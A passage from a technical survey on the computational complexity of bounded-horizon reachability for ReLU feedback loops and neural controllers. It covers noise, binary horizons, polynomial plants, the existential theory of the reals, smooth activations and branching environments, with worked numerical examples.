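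Their construction needs no separate coordinate for the guesses. The initial region fixes the first digits of the tape, which describe the problem to solve, and leaves the rest free. For the description 01, the region would be the interval from 7/16 to 1/2, which contains every tape that begins with those bits. The error coordinate then has to check the tape itself.

Propagating an interval forward decides reachability in polynomial time for every fixed loop with one state variable. If P ≠ NP, the smallest state dimension in which reachability is NP-hard for some fixed loop is therefore two, three or four.

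### What happens without exactness

The proof relies on the condition e = 0. Suppose the target instead allows e ≤ 10^−6, and let g start at 1/2 + 2^−42. The first bit is then b = 2^−40, and the error is also 2^−40, or about 10^−12, which the target allows. If the machine writes this bit on top of a stack, the stack's value is off by 2^−41. Removing a symbol multiplies this discrepancy by 4, so after 20 removals it reaches 1/2, the difference between a 0 and a 1 on top of the stack. The loop can then compute with tape contents that the machine never wrote and may accept an unsatisfiable formula.

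A small change to F repairs this. Let L ≥ 1 be a bound on how much one step of the simulation can magnify a difference in the stacks, the internal state or the guessed bit, and replace the rule for the error coordinate by

e′ = min(1, Le + min(b, 1 − b) + ReLU(−g′)).

The error e now bounds how far the trajectory can be from an honest run, in which every fractional bit is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. As long as e is below 1, the two runs differ by at most Le. Let the target require e ≤ 1/(4L) and a value of at least 3/4 for the variable that is 1 when the machine has accepted. At any point in this target, the two runs differ by at most 1/4, so the variable is at least 1/2 in the honest run. It can only be 0 or 1 there, so it must be 1, and the honest run accepts. The target now has an interior whose width doesn't shrink as the formula grows, and the loop is still fixed. Bournez and colleagues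 state a related result for narrow networks, that approximating the smallest output reachable within k steps is NP-hard for any fixed error below 1/4.

The initial region can't be widened in the same way, because the tape coordinate must specify a single formula and the codes of two different n-bit formulas may be only about 1/4^n apart.

Noise during the run is a more serious problem than a wide target. Siegelmann observes that small enough changes to a recurrent network don't affect its computation over any finite time, but for this loop, how small they must be depends on the horizon. As Bournez and colleagues explain, an error ε in a stack grows to about 4^k · ε after k removals, so 50 removals multiply it by about 10^30. The repaired error coordinate doesn't help, because it also magnifies noise and would soon reject valid guesses. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, g can hold only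 about 26 guesses, and the tape coordinate can hold a formula of only about 26 bits.

Noise thus limits the loop's memory. If every step may add an error of up to 10^−6, symbols more than about ten places deep in a stack are no longer reliable. A fixed network can't correct such errors by rounding to the nearest valid encoding, because some valid encodings are arbitrarily close together. If the tape length is bounded, however, the encodings can be kept apart. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026), the encodings of different configurations of a machine with S tape cells are at least 1/4^(S+1) apart, and the simulation tolerates errors that are sufficiently small compared with this gap. The problem remains PSPACE-hard under such noise, but the permitted noise for 100 cells is below 2^−900. As S grows without limit, the tolerance goes to zero,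 and the unbounded problem is no longer undecidable under any fixed amount of noise. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) describes this as a general connection between the memory a computation needs and the precision at which a system remains robust.

If a fixed loop stays in a bounded region and rounds every state to a fixed number of digits, it has only finitely many states. An algorithm can then mark which states are reachable after each step, in time proportional to k, so the problem is no longer hard, at least in theory. In practice there can be too many states to mark, since four state variables with 24 binary digits each give 2^96 states, or about 8 × 10^28. Bazille and colleagues also considered the case in which each step may deviate from F by any amount up to ε, instead of rounding in a prescribed way, and left its complexity open.

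## When the horizon is written in binary

When k is written in binary, adding one bit can double both the depth of the unrolled network and the length of the numbers passing through it. An efficient method would have to compute the state at step k without going through the steps before it.

Such a method exists for the tent map T. The graph of T^k is a zigzag with slopes 2^k and −2^k. The state after k steps from x depends only on y, the remainder of 2^k · x after division by 2. The state is y if y ≤ 1, and 2 − y otherwise. For x = 1/10, this requires only the remainder of 2^k modulo 20, which repeated squaring finds without handling long numbers. For k = 10, 2^k = 1,024 leaves the remainder 4, so y and the state are both 0.4. For k = 10^18, about 60 squarings give the remainder 16, so y = 1.6 and the state is again 0.4. No such shortcut exists for ReLU loops in general, even from a single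 starting point.

### From one starting point

Balaji and colleagues study programs whose commands take maxima, sums and differences of integer variables, such as x ← max(x + y, 2y). The problem is to decide, given a program, starting values and a number k, whether x ≥ y after the whole program runs k times. This problem is P-complete when k is written in unary, and they prove that it is EXPTIME-complete when k is written in binary.

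The theorem applies to feedback loops because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The command above becomes x ← 2y + ReLU(x − y), which takes one neuron. A maximum of several terms takes one neuron for each term after the first, and successive commands become successive layers. The final test x ≥ y becomes a target region defined by one inequality. As before, adding a state variable that counts the steps turns the "exactly k" question into a "within k" question.

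Single-point reachability with k in binary is therefore EXPTIME-hard. It is also in EXPTIME, because simulating the loop takes at most exponentially many steps on numbers of at most exponential length. Since P provably differs from EXPTIME, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

### Storing an exponentially long tape in integers

The hardness proof starts with a Turing machine that may run for up to 2^n moves and use up to 2^n tape cells. It represents the tape as two stacks and encodes each stack as a single integer, rather than as a base-4 fraction as in Siegelmann and Sontag, because the programs cannot divide.

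Each stack symbol takes three bits: 110 for the letter a, 101 for b and 100 for an empty cell, with the top of the stack in the leading bits. Both stacks always have the same height h, and a counter ℓ = 2^(3h−4) stores the place value of the leading bit of the second symbol from the top. (The paper's formula for ℓ is shifted by one symbol relative to its own inequalities, which this version satisfies.)

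Two empty cells give 100100 in binary, which is 36, with ℓ = 4. To push an a, the program multiplies ℓ by 8, giving 32, and adds 12ℓ = 384 to the stack, giving 420, or 110100100. It also multiplies the other stack by 8, which pads it with zeros at the bottom and keeps the heights equal. To pop the a again, the program subtracts 12ℓ and multiplies by 8, giving 288, or 100100000, so the stacks never get shorter.

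Multiplying by 8 takes three doublings, so each push or pop needs only a fixed number of additions and subtractions. This avoids the exponential slowdown of a two-counter machine. A program can also read the top symbol by comparing the stack's value v with 10ℓ and 12ℓ. The symbol is a if v ≥ 12ℓ, b if 10ℓ ≤ v < 12ℓ, and an empty cell otherwise.

### Masking the instructions that should not run

The result so far is a counter program, which is a numbered list of additions, subtractions and tests of the form "if c₁ ≥ c₂, go to instruction t". A program built from max, + and − has no jumps, so it executes all its commands on every run. The reduction therefore includes commands for every instruction and cancels the effect of every instruction except the current one.

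To keep track of the current instruction q, every counter x has a companion variable Q = qx. In the commands for instruction p, the reduction replaces x by

max(0, x + min(Q − px, px − Q)).

This equals x if p = q and 0 otherwise. For x = 7 and q = 3, so that Q = 21, the calculation is:

| Instruction p | Q − px | Smaller of Q − px and px − Q | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | −7 | max(0, 0) = 0 |
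| 3 | 0 | 0 | max(0, 7) = 7 |
| 5 | −14 | −14 | max(0, −7) = 0 |

The base-4 construction used a simpler mask, clip(x + r − 1) with r equal to 0 or 1, but that works only for x between 0 and 1. Here the counters grow without limit, so any fixed constant we subtract will eventually be too small to cancel x. Q − px is a multiple of x, so it grows with the counter.

Tests need a second mask, max(0, x + min(0, c₁ − c₂)). It equals x if c₁ ≥ c₂, and 0 if c₁ is smaller than c₂ by at least x. If c₁ is smaller by less than x, the mask gives a value between 0 and x, which makes the calculation wrong. Suppose a stack of height 3 has a b on top of two empty cells, so v = 356 and ℓ = 32. Testing for an a by comparing v with 12ℓ = 384 would give a difference of −28, and masking x = 356 would give 328 instead of 0. The program therefore multiplies both sides by 64 and compares 64v with 64 · 12ℓ. The difference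 is now −1,792, and the mask gives 0.

The factor 64 is always enough because v differs from the threshold by at least ℓ/4, while both stacks stay below 16ℓ. This is why the stacks must have equal heights. If one could be much taller than the other, its value could exceed any fixed multiple of the difference in a test on the shorter one. (The two numbers being compared, 64v and 64 · 12ℓ, are themselves larger than their difference. To mask them, the reduction masks v and ℓ and multiplies the results by the same constants.)

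Adding x to Q moves the program to the next instruction. A jump from instruction p to instruction t adds another (t − p − 1)x, masked by the test. If the last instruction, number m, is "halt", the machine has halted when the companion of ℓ is at least mℓ. Each run of the program executes one instruction, so a horizon proportional to 2^n covers the whole computation and takes only about n bits to write.

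### How much of the simulation one can skip

If the weights may be fractions, the base-4 stacks give the lower bound more directly. One fixed loop can simulate, for exponentially many steps, a Turing machine that decides an EXPTIME-complete problem. The state stays in a bounded region, and only the starting point and the horizon depend on the input. Single-point reachability is therefore EXPTIME-complete even for one fixed loop. The longer chain of Balaji and colleagues shows that integer weights are enough if the state may grow.

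The fixed loop also limits how much time any shortcut can save. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problem can be solved by a Turing machine in time 2^n but not in time 2^(cn) for any c < 1. A loop that stores each of this machine's tapes as two stacks can simulate each move in a fixed number of steps. For that loop, no Turing machine can decide k-step reachability in time k^0.99. Running the loop step by step is therefore close to optimal, apart from the time spent on arithmetic with long numbers.

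### Why polynomial memory doesn't seem to be enough

The state consists of only d numbers, and their digits can be recomputed when needed instead of stored if the activation pattern has a short description. Suppose a small finite-state machine prints which neurons are on at each step. Combining its states with those of the loop gives a larger matrix whose t-th power determines the loop's state after t steps. An algorithm can find the sign of any entry of such a power in polynomial memory by computing with remainders modulo many small numbers. It could therefore try all small finite-state machines, check at every step that the signs match the printed pattern, and then test the target.

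Balaji and colleagues discuss the corresponding question for value iteration, where the choices of the best policy take the place of the activation pattern. If those choices always had a suitably short description, the problem would be in PSPACE. Their theorem implies that they don't always have one, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME. By the same argument, unless the two classes are equal, some ReLU loops switch their neurons in an order that no small finite-state machine can reproduce.

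EXPTIME-hardness does not follow automatically from P-completeness, even though many problems become exponentially harder when a short description replaces a large input, and a loop with a binary horizon is a short description of a huge unrolled network. The usual proofs need a circuit that is exponentially wide as well as deep, so that one layer can hold the whole tape of an exponential-time machine. The unrolled network is exponentially deep but has only s neurons per step. If each neuron held a single bit, one step would hold s bits, and an algorithm could simulate the network in polynomial memory. The proof of Balaji and colleagues avoids this limit by storing the tape in the digits of a few numbers.

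### From a region of starting points

For an initial region, the activation pattern still serves as a certificate, as in the proof by Sälzer and Lange. With k in binary, checking this certificate takes at most exponential time, so reachability from a region is in NEXPTIME. Trying every pattern instead would take doubly exponential time. For 20 neurons and 2^20 steps, there are up to 2^(20,971,520) patterns.

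The guessed-digit machine from the previous section gives a matching lower bound when it runs for exponentially many steps. Some nondeterministic machine solves a NEXPTIME-complete problem in 2^q moves, where q is a polynomial in the input length. The loop is again fixed, and the initial and target regions are the same as before, with the machine's input in place of the 3-SAT formula. A suitable value of the guess coordinate g may need about 2 · 2^q binary digits, but the instance does not have to list them, and the horizon takes only about q bits to write.

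In their published proof for four state variables, Bournez and colleagues use a single reduction for unary horizons, binary horizons and no horizon at all, with the same network and the same kinds of regions in each case. One coordinate holds both the machine's internal state, in its first few base-4 digits, and the part of the tape to the right of the head. Together with the single-point results, this gives:

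| Start | k in unary | k in binary | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| A region | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

Because NP differs from NEXPTIME, yes-answers for regions don't always have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time when the horizon is written in binary. Nobody has proved that the problem is harder for a region than for a point. If P equals NP, then EXPTIME equals NEXPTIME.

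*Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) proves an older, similar result for systems that switch between modes while their variables grow at constant or bounded nonnegative rates. Reachability for these systems is NEXPTIME-complete when the time limit is written in binary. A time limit alone doesn't bound the number of mode switches, so they show how to shorten any successful run to at most exponentially many switches. Their algorithm then guesses the sequence of switches and solves one large linear program.

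Their lower bound also stores a tape in binary fractions and simulates each move of a Turing machine in at most seven time units. It avoids the problem of invalid digits because the automaton can choose between several switches during the run. A ReLU loop has no choices after it starts, so its starting state must contain all the guesses.

### The case of two state variables

Bazille and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they did not know the complexity of their bounded-time problems when the time limit is written in binary. Their input lists every affine piece of the map, but for a fixed loop this list has constant length. Applying the construction by Bournez and colleagues to one fixed machine therefore shows that reachability is NEXPTIME-complete for four or more variables. With one variable, moving an interval forward takes at most exponential time, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

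With two variables, the problem lies between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME. The NEXPTIME upper bound holds in every dimension. The lower bound comes from simulating a two-stack machine, with the left stack stored in a, the right stack in b, and the machine's internal state in the first digits of a. For each internal state and pair of top symbols, the valid points lie in a small rectangle, and the machine's next move is an affine map on it. Gaps separate the rectangles, so a continuous piecewise-affine map can join these affine maps. A trajectory that starts at a valid point never enters the gaps, so reachability from a point is EXPTIME-complete for two variables.

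Since a single point is a polyhedron, reachability from a region is at least EXPTIME-hard. (If the region must have an interior, one can add a box that lies away from the rectangles and that the map sends to the starting point in its first step.) Whether reachability from a region is NEXPTIME-hard remains open, because the argument for four variables doesn't carry over. The guesses would have to be digits of the tape, and most starting points in the region would have invalid digits. Such points fall into the gaps, where the map blends unrelated moves and might lead them back to an accepting state. The two variables both hold tape, so no coordinate is left to record the error.

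The reduction from SUBSET-SUM controls invalid digits in two dimensions, but it uses a separate strip of the square for each decision, so exponentially many decisions would require exponentially many pieces. A proof of NEXPTIME-hardness would need a way to reject invalid digits with polynomially many pieces and no extra coordinate.

### Loops that never switch

If the same activation pattern holds at every step, the loop is affine and the hard cases above do not arise. With a constant 1 appended to the state, one matrix M describes a step and M^k describes k steps. The sign of a weighted sum of the entries of M^k then determines whether the final state satisfies a linear inequality. For a box of starting states, testing this sign at each corner is enough.

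Repeated squaring computes M^1000 with 14 matrix multiplications, but it doesn't solve the problem for large k, because the entries can have exponentially many digits. Galby, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015), in *On Matrix Powering in Low Dimensions*, gave an algorithm that finds the sign without computing the entries. It runs in polynomial time for 2 × 2 matrices with k in binary, and also for 3 × 3 matrices if the entries of M are in unary. Because of the appended 1, the 3 × 3 case covers affine loops with two state variables.

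Multiplying by the matrix M with rows (3, −4) and (4, 3) stretches a vector by a factor of 5 and rotates it by θ = 0.927295… radians. The top left entry of M^k is therefore 5^k cos(kθ). It is −7 for k = 2 and −117 for k = 3. For k = 1,000, the entry has 699 decimal digits, but its sign is the sign of cos(927.295…). Subtracting 147 full turns leaves an angle of about 3.667, whose cosine is about −0.865, so the entry is negative. In this case, knowing θ to a few more digits than k has is enough to determine the sign.

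kθ might lie extremely close to an angle where the cosine changes sign, which would make the sign hard to determine. A theorem of Alan Baker on sums of logarithms limits how close it can be. Either the cosine is exactly 0, which one can test separately, or the distance is at least 1/k^C, where C is at most polynomial in the size of the matrix and the inequality. Polynomially many digits of θ and π are therefore always enough to determine the sign. The bound in the proof is far from practical, because C contains the factor 768^10, or about 7 × 10^28, but Galby and colleagues expect a careful implementation to need far fewer digits.

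A 3 × 3 matrix can add a third term that shrinks relative to the rotating one. If the entries of M are in unary, this term shrinks fast enough that either it can be ignored or k is small enough to compute M^k directly. If they are in binary, the decay may be exponentially slow. In four or more dimensions, several rotating terms of equal magnitude can overlap, and Galby and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm even for a fixed matrix. In every dimension, the question reduces to PosSLP, the sign problem for arithmetic circuits. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) places PosSLP in a class contained in PSPACE.

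These results concern only the sign at step k. Confirming that no neuron switches earlier, or that the trajectory doesn't pass through the target on the way, requires knowing the signs at all the steps before k. Such questions can be much harder than finding a single sign. For example, without a horizon, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide if one chosen entry of M^t is nonnegative from some t on. For all entries together, D'Costa (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm in *Eventual Nonnegativity of a Matrix Is in P*.

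The whole matrix is easier to handle than a single entry because products of nonnegative matrices are nonnegative. If M² and M³ have no negative entries, then no later power does either, since every whole number from 2 on is a sum of twos and threes. This argument doesn't work for a single entry, which can keep changing sign. For example, the sequence 1 − 2(−1)^t is 3 at every odd t and −1 at every even t.

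### When binary is the right model

The benchmark loops in the first section's table run for 10 to 50 steps, and an introductory example in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) runs for five. For horizons this short, writing k in binary saves only a few symbols in an input that is mostly the network's description, so the unary results describe the difficulty better.

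Binary encoding suits long missions with frequent updates. A satellite controller that acts ten times a second for 15 years takes about 4.7 billion steps, a horizon that fits in 33 bits. If the controller has 100 neurons, the unrolled network would have about 470 billion neurons. A useful method for checking a region of starting states would have to take far less time than building this network. A single starting state is easier to check in practice, since simulating the whole mission in floating point at a million steps per second takes about 79 minutes, although the running time is exponential in the number of bits in k.

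The lower bounds also depend on exact numbers with ever more digits. A base-4 stack that gains one symbol at each of 4.7 billion steps would fill more than a gigabyte, whereas a real controller stores a few dozen bits per variable. If the loop rounds each of its bounded state variables to n binary digits, with n in unary, then reachability with k in binary is PSPACE-complete, as is the rounded problem of Bazille and colleagues, which has no horizon. The same algorithm solves both problems, and they coincide once k is at least the number of rounded states. For a long mission on a digital controller, rounding is a more realistic model than exact arithmetic.

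Engineers can also avoid the horizon by looking for an invariant, a set that contains the initial region, excludes the target, and that F maps into itself. For the loop x/2 + 1/2 started in [0,1], the interval [0,1] is an invariant, and checking one step proves that the state never exceeds 1. But not every safe loop has an invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every one did, an algorithm could search for an invariant and for a trajectory into the target at the same time. One search would always succeed, contradicting the undecidability theorem of Schilling and Zimmermann.

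## Polynomial plants, smooth activations and branching environments

With k in unary, k-step reachability is in NP for two reasons. Every rule in the loop is piecewise affine, so fixing the activation pattern leaves a linear program. The problem is also only to decide whether some combination of choices reaches the target, so a certificate can list those choices. Many real systems lack one of these properties. Air drag grows with the square of the speed, some controllers use smooth neurons, and some specifications require a safe response to every possible action of the environment.

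### A plant that squares its state

The loop x → x², started at 1/2, passes through 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. After k steps the state is 1/2^(2^k), and its denominator has 2^k + 1 bits. After fifty steps that is about 10^15 bits, or 141 terabytes. Simulating a single trajectory exactly can therefore take exponential time. The same task is in P for ReLU loops with affine plants, because an affine step adds at most a fixed number of bits.

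The list of operations that produced such a number is a much shorter description of it. Bläser, Dörfler and Jindal (2024), in *PosSLP and Sum of Squares*, define a straight-line program as a sequence of integers that starts with 1 and continues with sums, differences or products of two earlier entries. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the last entry is positive. With m operations, this entry can be as large as 2^(2^m), so writing it out is impractical. Approximating it with a few digits can also fail, because the last operation may subtract two huge numbers that are almost equal.

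A feedback loop with a quadratic plant and no neurons can run any straight-line program. It has one state variable per entry, and at every step it recomputes all of them at once from their current values. For the program 1, 1 + 1, 2 · 2, 4 · 4, the trajectory is

(1, 0, 0, 0) → (1, 2, 0, 0) → (1, 2, 4, 0) → (1, 2, 4, 16).

Each step makes at least one more entry correct, so m steps are enough. Conversely, a PosSLP solver can simulate any polynomial loop from a given starting point. The state remains a straight-line program, so the solver can find the sign of each neuron's input, which determines whether the neuron is on. Reachability from one point is thus as hard as PosSLP, up to polynomially many calls to the solver.

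Nobody knows exactly how hard PosSLP is. Bläser and colleagues point out that no nontrivial hardness result for it has been proved unconditionally. But a fast algorithm would be surprising, because it would let ordinary computers efficiently simulate exact real arithmetic for yes-or-no problems. It would also efficiently solve the well-known geometry problem of deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger.

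### No middle ground between ReLUs and multiplication

One might hope that a mildly nonlinear plant would be easier to follow than one that multiplies. Mamino (2014), in *On the Computing Power of +, -, and ×*, proved that in a broad class of cases it isn't. The theorem concerns circuits without inputs, built from a finite set of gates, and asks whether the output is positive. It has four hypotheses:

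- The set of gates includes addition and subtraction.
- Every gate computes a continuous function.
- Polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients can describe the graph of every gate.
- The numbers that circuits can produce from these gates are dense in the real line.

If all the gates are piecewise linear, the sign problem is in P. Otherwise it is equivalent to PosSLP, meaning that each problem can be solved in polynomial time by repeatedly calling an algorithm for the other.

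The gates +, −, ReLU, 1 and x/2 satisfy the hypotheses and are piecewise linear, so their sign problem is in P. Adding the gate x² makes the problem equivalent to PosSLP, because products can be computed from squares using xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Adding √|x| has the same effect, even though a square root makes large numbers smaller. The theorem doesn't cover the sigmoid or the sine, whose graphs have no such polynomial description, and Mamino left such functions for future work.

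### From a region: the existential theory of the reals

When the loop can start anywhere in a region, a polynomial plant can also make the starting state hard to write down in a certificate. Suppose the loop x → x² starts in [1, 2] and the target is the single point 2. The only starting state that reaches the target after exactly k ≥ 1 steps is the 2^k-th root of 2. This number is irrational, so a certificate cannot list all its digits, and it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients and degree below 2^k.

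One can still keep every state as a variable and write x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁² and so on, which takes one short equation per step. ReLUs fit into the same system without any binary variables, because y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether such a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ consists of all problems that translate into it in polynomial time. With a polynomial plant and k in unary, k-step reachability is therefore in ∃ℝ. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the class, which includes many geometric problems. NP is contained in ∃ℝ because the equation x(x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE.

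With polynomial plants, bounded-horizon reachability is already ∃ℝ-hard for one step. Any instance of the existential theory of the reals can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations f₁(x) = 0, …, f_m(x) = 0 by adding variables for intermediate results. Let the plant map x to (f₁(x), …, f_m(x)), with idle variables to make the dimensions match, and let the target be the origin. If the initial region is the whole space, the loop reaches the target in one step exactly when the system has a solution.

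The initial region can also be a box. A solvable system has a solution whose coordinates are at most B = 2^(2^p) in absolute value, where p is polynomial in the length of the input. Extra variables u₀ = 1/2, u₁ = u₀², …, u_p = u_{p−1}² give u_p = 1/B. Replacing x by y/u_p and multiplying each equation by u_p² keeps the equations quadratic and moves the solution into the box from −1 to 1. For example, x² = 9 becomes y² = 9u_p². One-step reachability is therefore ∃ℝ-complete for quadratic plants, whereas it is NP-complete for ReLU loops with affine plants.

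### A lower upper bound in autumn 2026

For decades, PSPACE was the best general upper bound on ∃ℝ. As late as June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) listed as open whether ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE.

The hierarchy starts with C₀P = P. The next level, C₁P = PP, contains the problems whose answer is yes exactly when more than half of all candidate certificates pass a polynomial-time check. C₂P contains the problems that a PP computation can solve if it may call a PP solver as a subroutine, and each higher level is built from the previous one in the same way. Meiburg's manuscript *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, dated September 29 and written almost entirely by ChatGPT, proves that ∃ℝ is contained in C₄P.

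An internal OpenAI model produced a similar proof, dated October 4 and released on October 6 with the results accompanying OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, gives the proof's title as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". According to Meiburg, it places ∃ℝ in C₂₆P, a weaker bound.

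The hierarchy is useful here because it can compute individual bits of exponentially long numbers without writing the numbers down. As *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) explains, one majority vote can combine exponentially many bits if each can be computed in polynomial time. A fixed number of nested votes can therefore evaluate an exponentially large circuit with a fixed number of layers, which is enough to add, multiply and divide long integers. The paper uses this to place the corresponding problem for complex solutions in the hierarchy. Over the real numbers, an algorithm must also distinguish real solutions from non-real ones.

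Meiburg's basic argument has four stages:

1. Combine the equations into one polynomial F that is never negative and equals 0 exactly at the solutions of the system. F also grows in every direction, so it has a minimum. If F is never 0, its minimum is at least 8/Δ, for a huge number Δ with a short description.
2. Add a tiny multiple of the sum of the sixth powers of the variables. The points where all derivatives of the new polynomial vanish then satisfy equations with leading terms x₁⁵, …, x_n⁵, so there are at most 5^n of them, including complex ones. The original system has a solution exactly when F is below 1/Δ at some real point among them.
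3. Compute with these points without finding them. Sums over all 5^n points are coefficients of polynomials that have short arithmetic circuits, so the counting hierarchy can read their bits.
4. Construct a test polynomial that is negative at one chosen real point with F below 1/Δ and positive at the other real points, then multiply its values over all the points. Complex points come in conjugate pairs, and each pair contributes a positive factor, so the product is negative. (The proof treats zeros separately.) A short list of derivative signs is enough to single out the chosen point, and the algorithm can guess it.

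For polynomial plants with k in unary, the upper bound on k-step reachability thus drops from PSPACE to C₄P. The problem can't be PSPACE-complete unless PSPACE equals C₄P, which would collapse the counting hierarchy to its fourth level. The theorem doesn't give a practical algorithm. It is also still open whether ∃ℝ is larger than NP. Meiburg also lowers the bound for PosSLP, and hence for following the trajectory from one starting point, to randomized polynomial time with a PP oracle.

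### Smooth activations

Bounding the horizon may no longer make reachability decidable if the network uses smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid σ(x) = e^x/(e^x + 1). In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied single passes through networks with four kinds of neurons: ReLU, σ, tanh and NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They proved that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that theory is decidable, and the question was still open when they wrote.

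In one direction, the proof only has to rewrite the neurons. It replaces y = σ(x) by (e^x + 1)y = e^x, and treats tanh and NLReLU similarly. In the other direction, a network must express multiplication and exponentials using fixed weights. A verification question asks whether suitable values exist, so it can use a neuron backwards, by asking for an a with σ(a) = x. For x between 0 and 1, the logarithms in the inverse functions then cancel to leave

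σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

At x = 1/2, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931 = ln(1/2). For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the network can express ab = c for positive numbers as ln a + ln b = ln c, and a case distinction handles the signs. The proof finishes with a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, which reduces Tarski's question to formulas that contain only "there exists" and a restricted exponential function.

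The second direction needs NLReLU, which is rare in practice. For networks with only ReLU, σ and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would give a verification algorithm, but Isac and colleagues left open whether the converse holds. They also cite earlier work showing that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. That result doesn't settle decidability for loops, because unrolling a loop over k steps adds at least one layer per step.

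Allowing a small error makes the problem much easier. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that one can decide in NP, up to a tolerance ε, whether the largest output of a sigmoid or ReLU network over a box is at least 0. The same reasoning extends to feedback loops if the state stays in a fixed box and each step magnifies differences by at most a factor of L. A rounding error then grows by at most a factor of L^k over k steps, so about k log₂ L extra bits per number keep it below the tolerance. The certificate is a rounded starting state, which one checks by running the loop at that precision.

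The same argument covers polynomial plants. On [0, 1], the map x → x² at most doubles the difference between two states, so about 71 bits per state are enough to follow it for 50 steps with a final error of 10⁻⁶, whereas the exact state can need 10^15 bits. For such loops, ∃ℝ-hardness and the link to Tarski's question both depend on asking for an exact answer.

### Disturbances that only help reach the target

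Wind, sensor noise and a pilot's reactions add inputs to the loop that the controller doesn't set. Suppose the next state is F(x) + w, where the disturbance w can be any vector in a polyhedron W and can change at every step. The usual safety question is whether some starting state and sequence of disturbances lead to the forbidden region. The disturbances are then extra unknowns in the linear program for each activation pattern, so the problem stays in NP.

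For example, the tent map can't reach 0.9 or more within three steps from [0.1, 0.11], because the largest value it reaches in those steps is 0.88. If each step can add a disturbance of up to 0.01, the trajectory 0.11 → 0.23 → 0.47 → 0.95 reaches the target. The linear program for the left branch has three more variables and is now feasible.

The environments of Akintunde and colleagues offer b possible next states instead of a continuous range, and bounded safety is still coNP-complete.

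### Alternating choices

The complexity changes when a specification mixes "some choice" with "every choice". Akintunde and colleagues write such specifications in a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), a language for systems with branching futures. The basic formulas are linear inequalities on the state, which can be combined with "and" and "or". EX^k φ means that φ holds after k steps on some path, and AX^k φ means that it holds after k steps on all paths. Formulas can be nested, so AX EX φ means that after every possible first step, some second step makes φ true.

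The order of the choices matters. Suppose the environment writes 0 or 1 into a state variable X₁ at the first step and into X₂ at the second, and φ requires the two values to differ. Then AX EX φ is true, because the second choice can always be the opposite of the first, but EX AX φ is false, because no first choice differs from both possible second choices.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that verifying a bounded CTL specification is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems whose no-answers have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. The lower bound is a reduction from deciding the truth of quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every X₁ there is an X₂ such that …", which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The environment can choose the truth value of one variable per step, while EX and AX replace the existential and universal quantifiers. The controller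 can be idle, so this hardness does not come from the neural network.

The upper bound comes from extending the mixed-integer program for reachability. The solver looks for a violation, so it works with the negated specification, in which EX and AX are swapped. For EX, binary variables select one of the b next states, and one copy of the remaining constraints is enough. For AX, all b next states must satisfy the rest of the formula, so the program needs b copies. Nesting AX k times gives b^k copies. With b = 3, this is 729 copies for six steps and about 7 × 10^23 for fifty. If the negated specification contains no AX, as in bounded safety, the program has polynomial size.

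These bounds leave a gap between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME. When the initial region is a polyhedron and k is in unary, the bound on the length of solutions to linear inequalities closes this gap. If some starting state x₀ violates the specification, the starting states that produce the same violation and the same activation patterns on all branches are the solutions to a system of linear inequalities in d unknowns, with coefficients of polynomial length. There can be exponentially many inequalities, but the bound doesn't depend on their number. (Strict inequalities require one more unknown.) Some violating state therefore has polynomial length.

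An algorithm can guess this state and explore the branches one after another, storing only the current path. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, and Savitch's theorem removes the need to guess, so the problem is PSPACE-complete. The program contains b^k copies because it writes down all branches at once.

The complexity rises with the number of quantifier alternations, and a long sequence of disturbances need not add many. The question of whether some starting state keeps a ReLU loop safe against every sequence of disturbances from W alternates only once, however long the horizon. By a similar argument, if such a starting state exists, then one with a short description exists, and checking it is a coNP problem. The question is therefore in NP with an NP solver as a subroutine, which is well below PSPACE as far as anyone knows.

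For polynomial plants, *Oracle Separations for ℝPH* (2025) defines a real polynomial hierarchy, in which each level allows a fixed number of alternating choices of real numbers. Meiburg shows that problems with w blocks of alternating choices are in C_{9w+17}P. The question about a safe starting state has two blocks, so it is in C₃₅P. If two sides take turns at every step, w grows with k, and no fixed level of the counting hierarchy covers all horizons. *Devil's Games and Qℝ* (2025) studies formulas like these, whose number of alternations grows with the input length.

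### Controllers with memory

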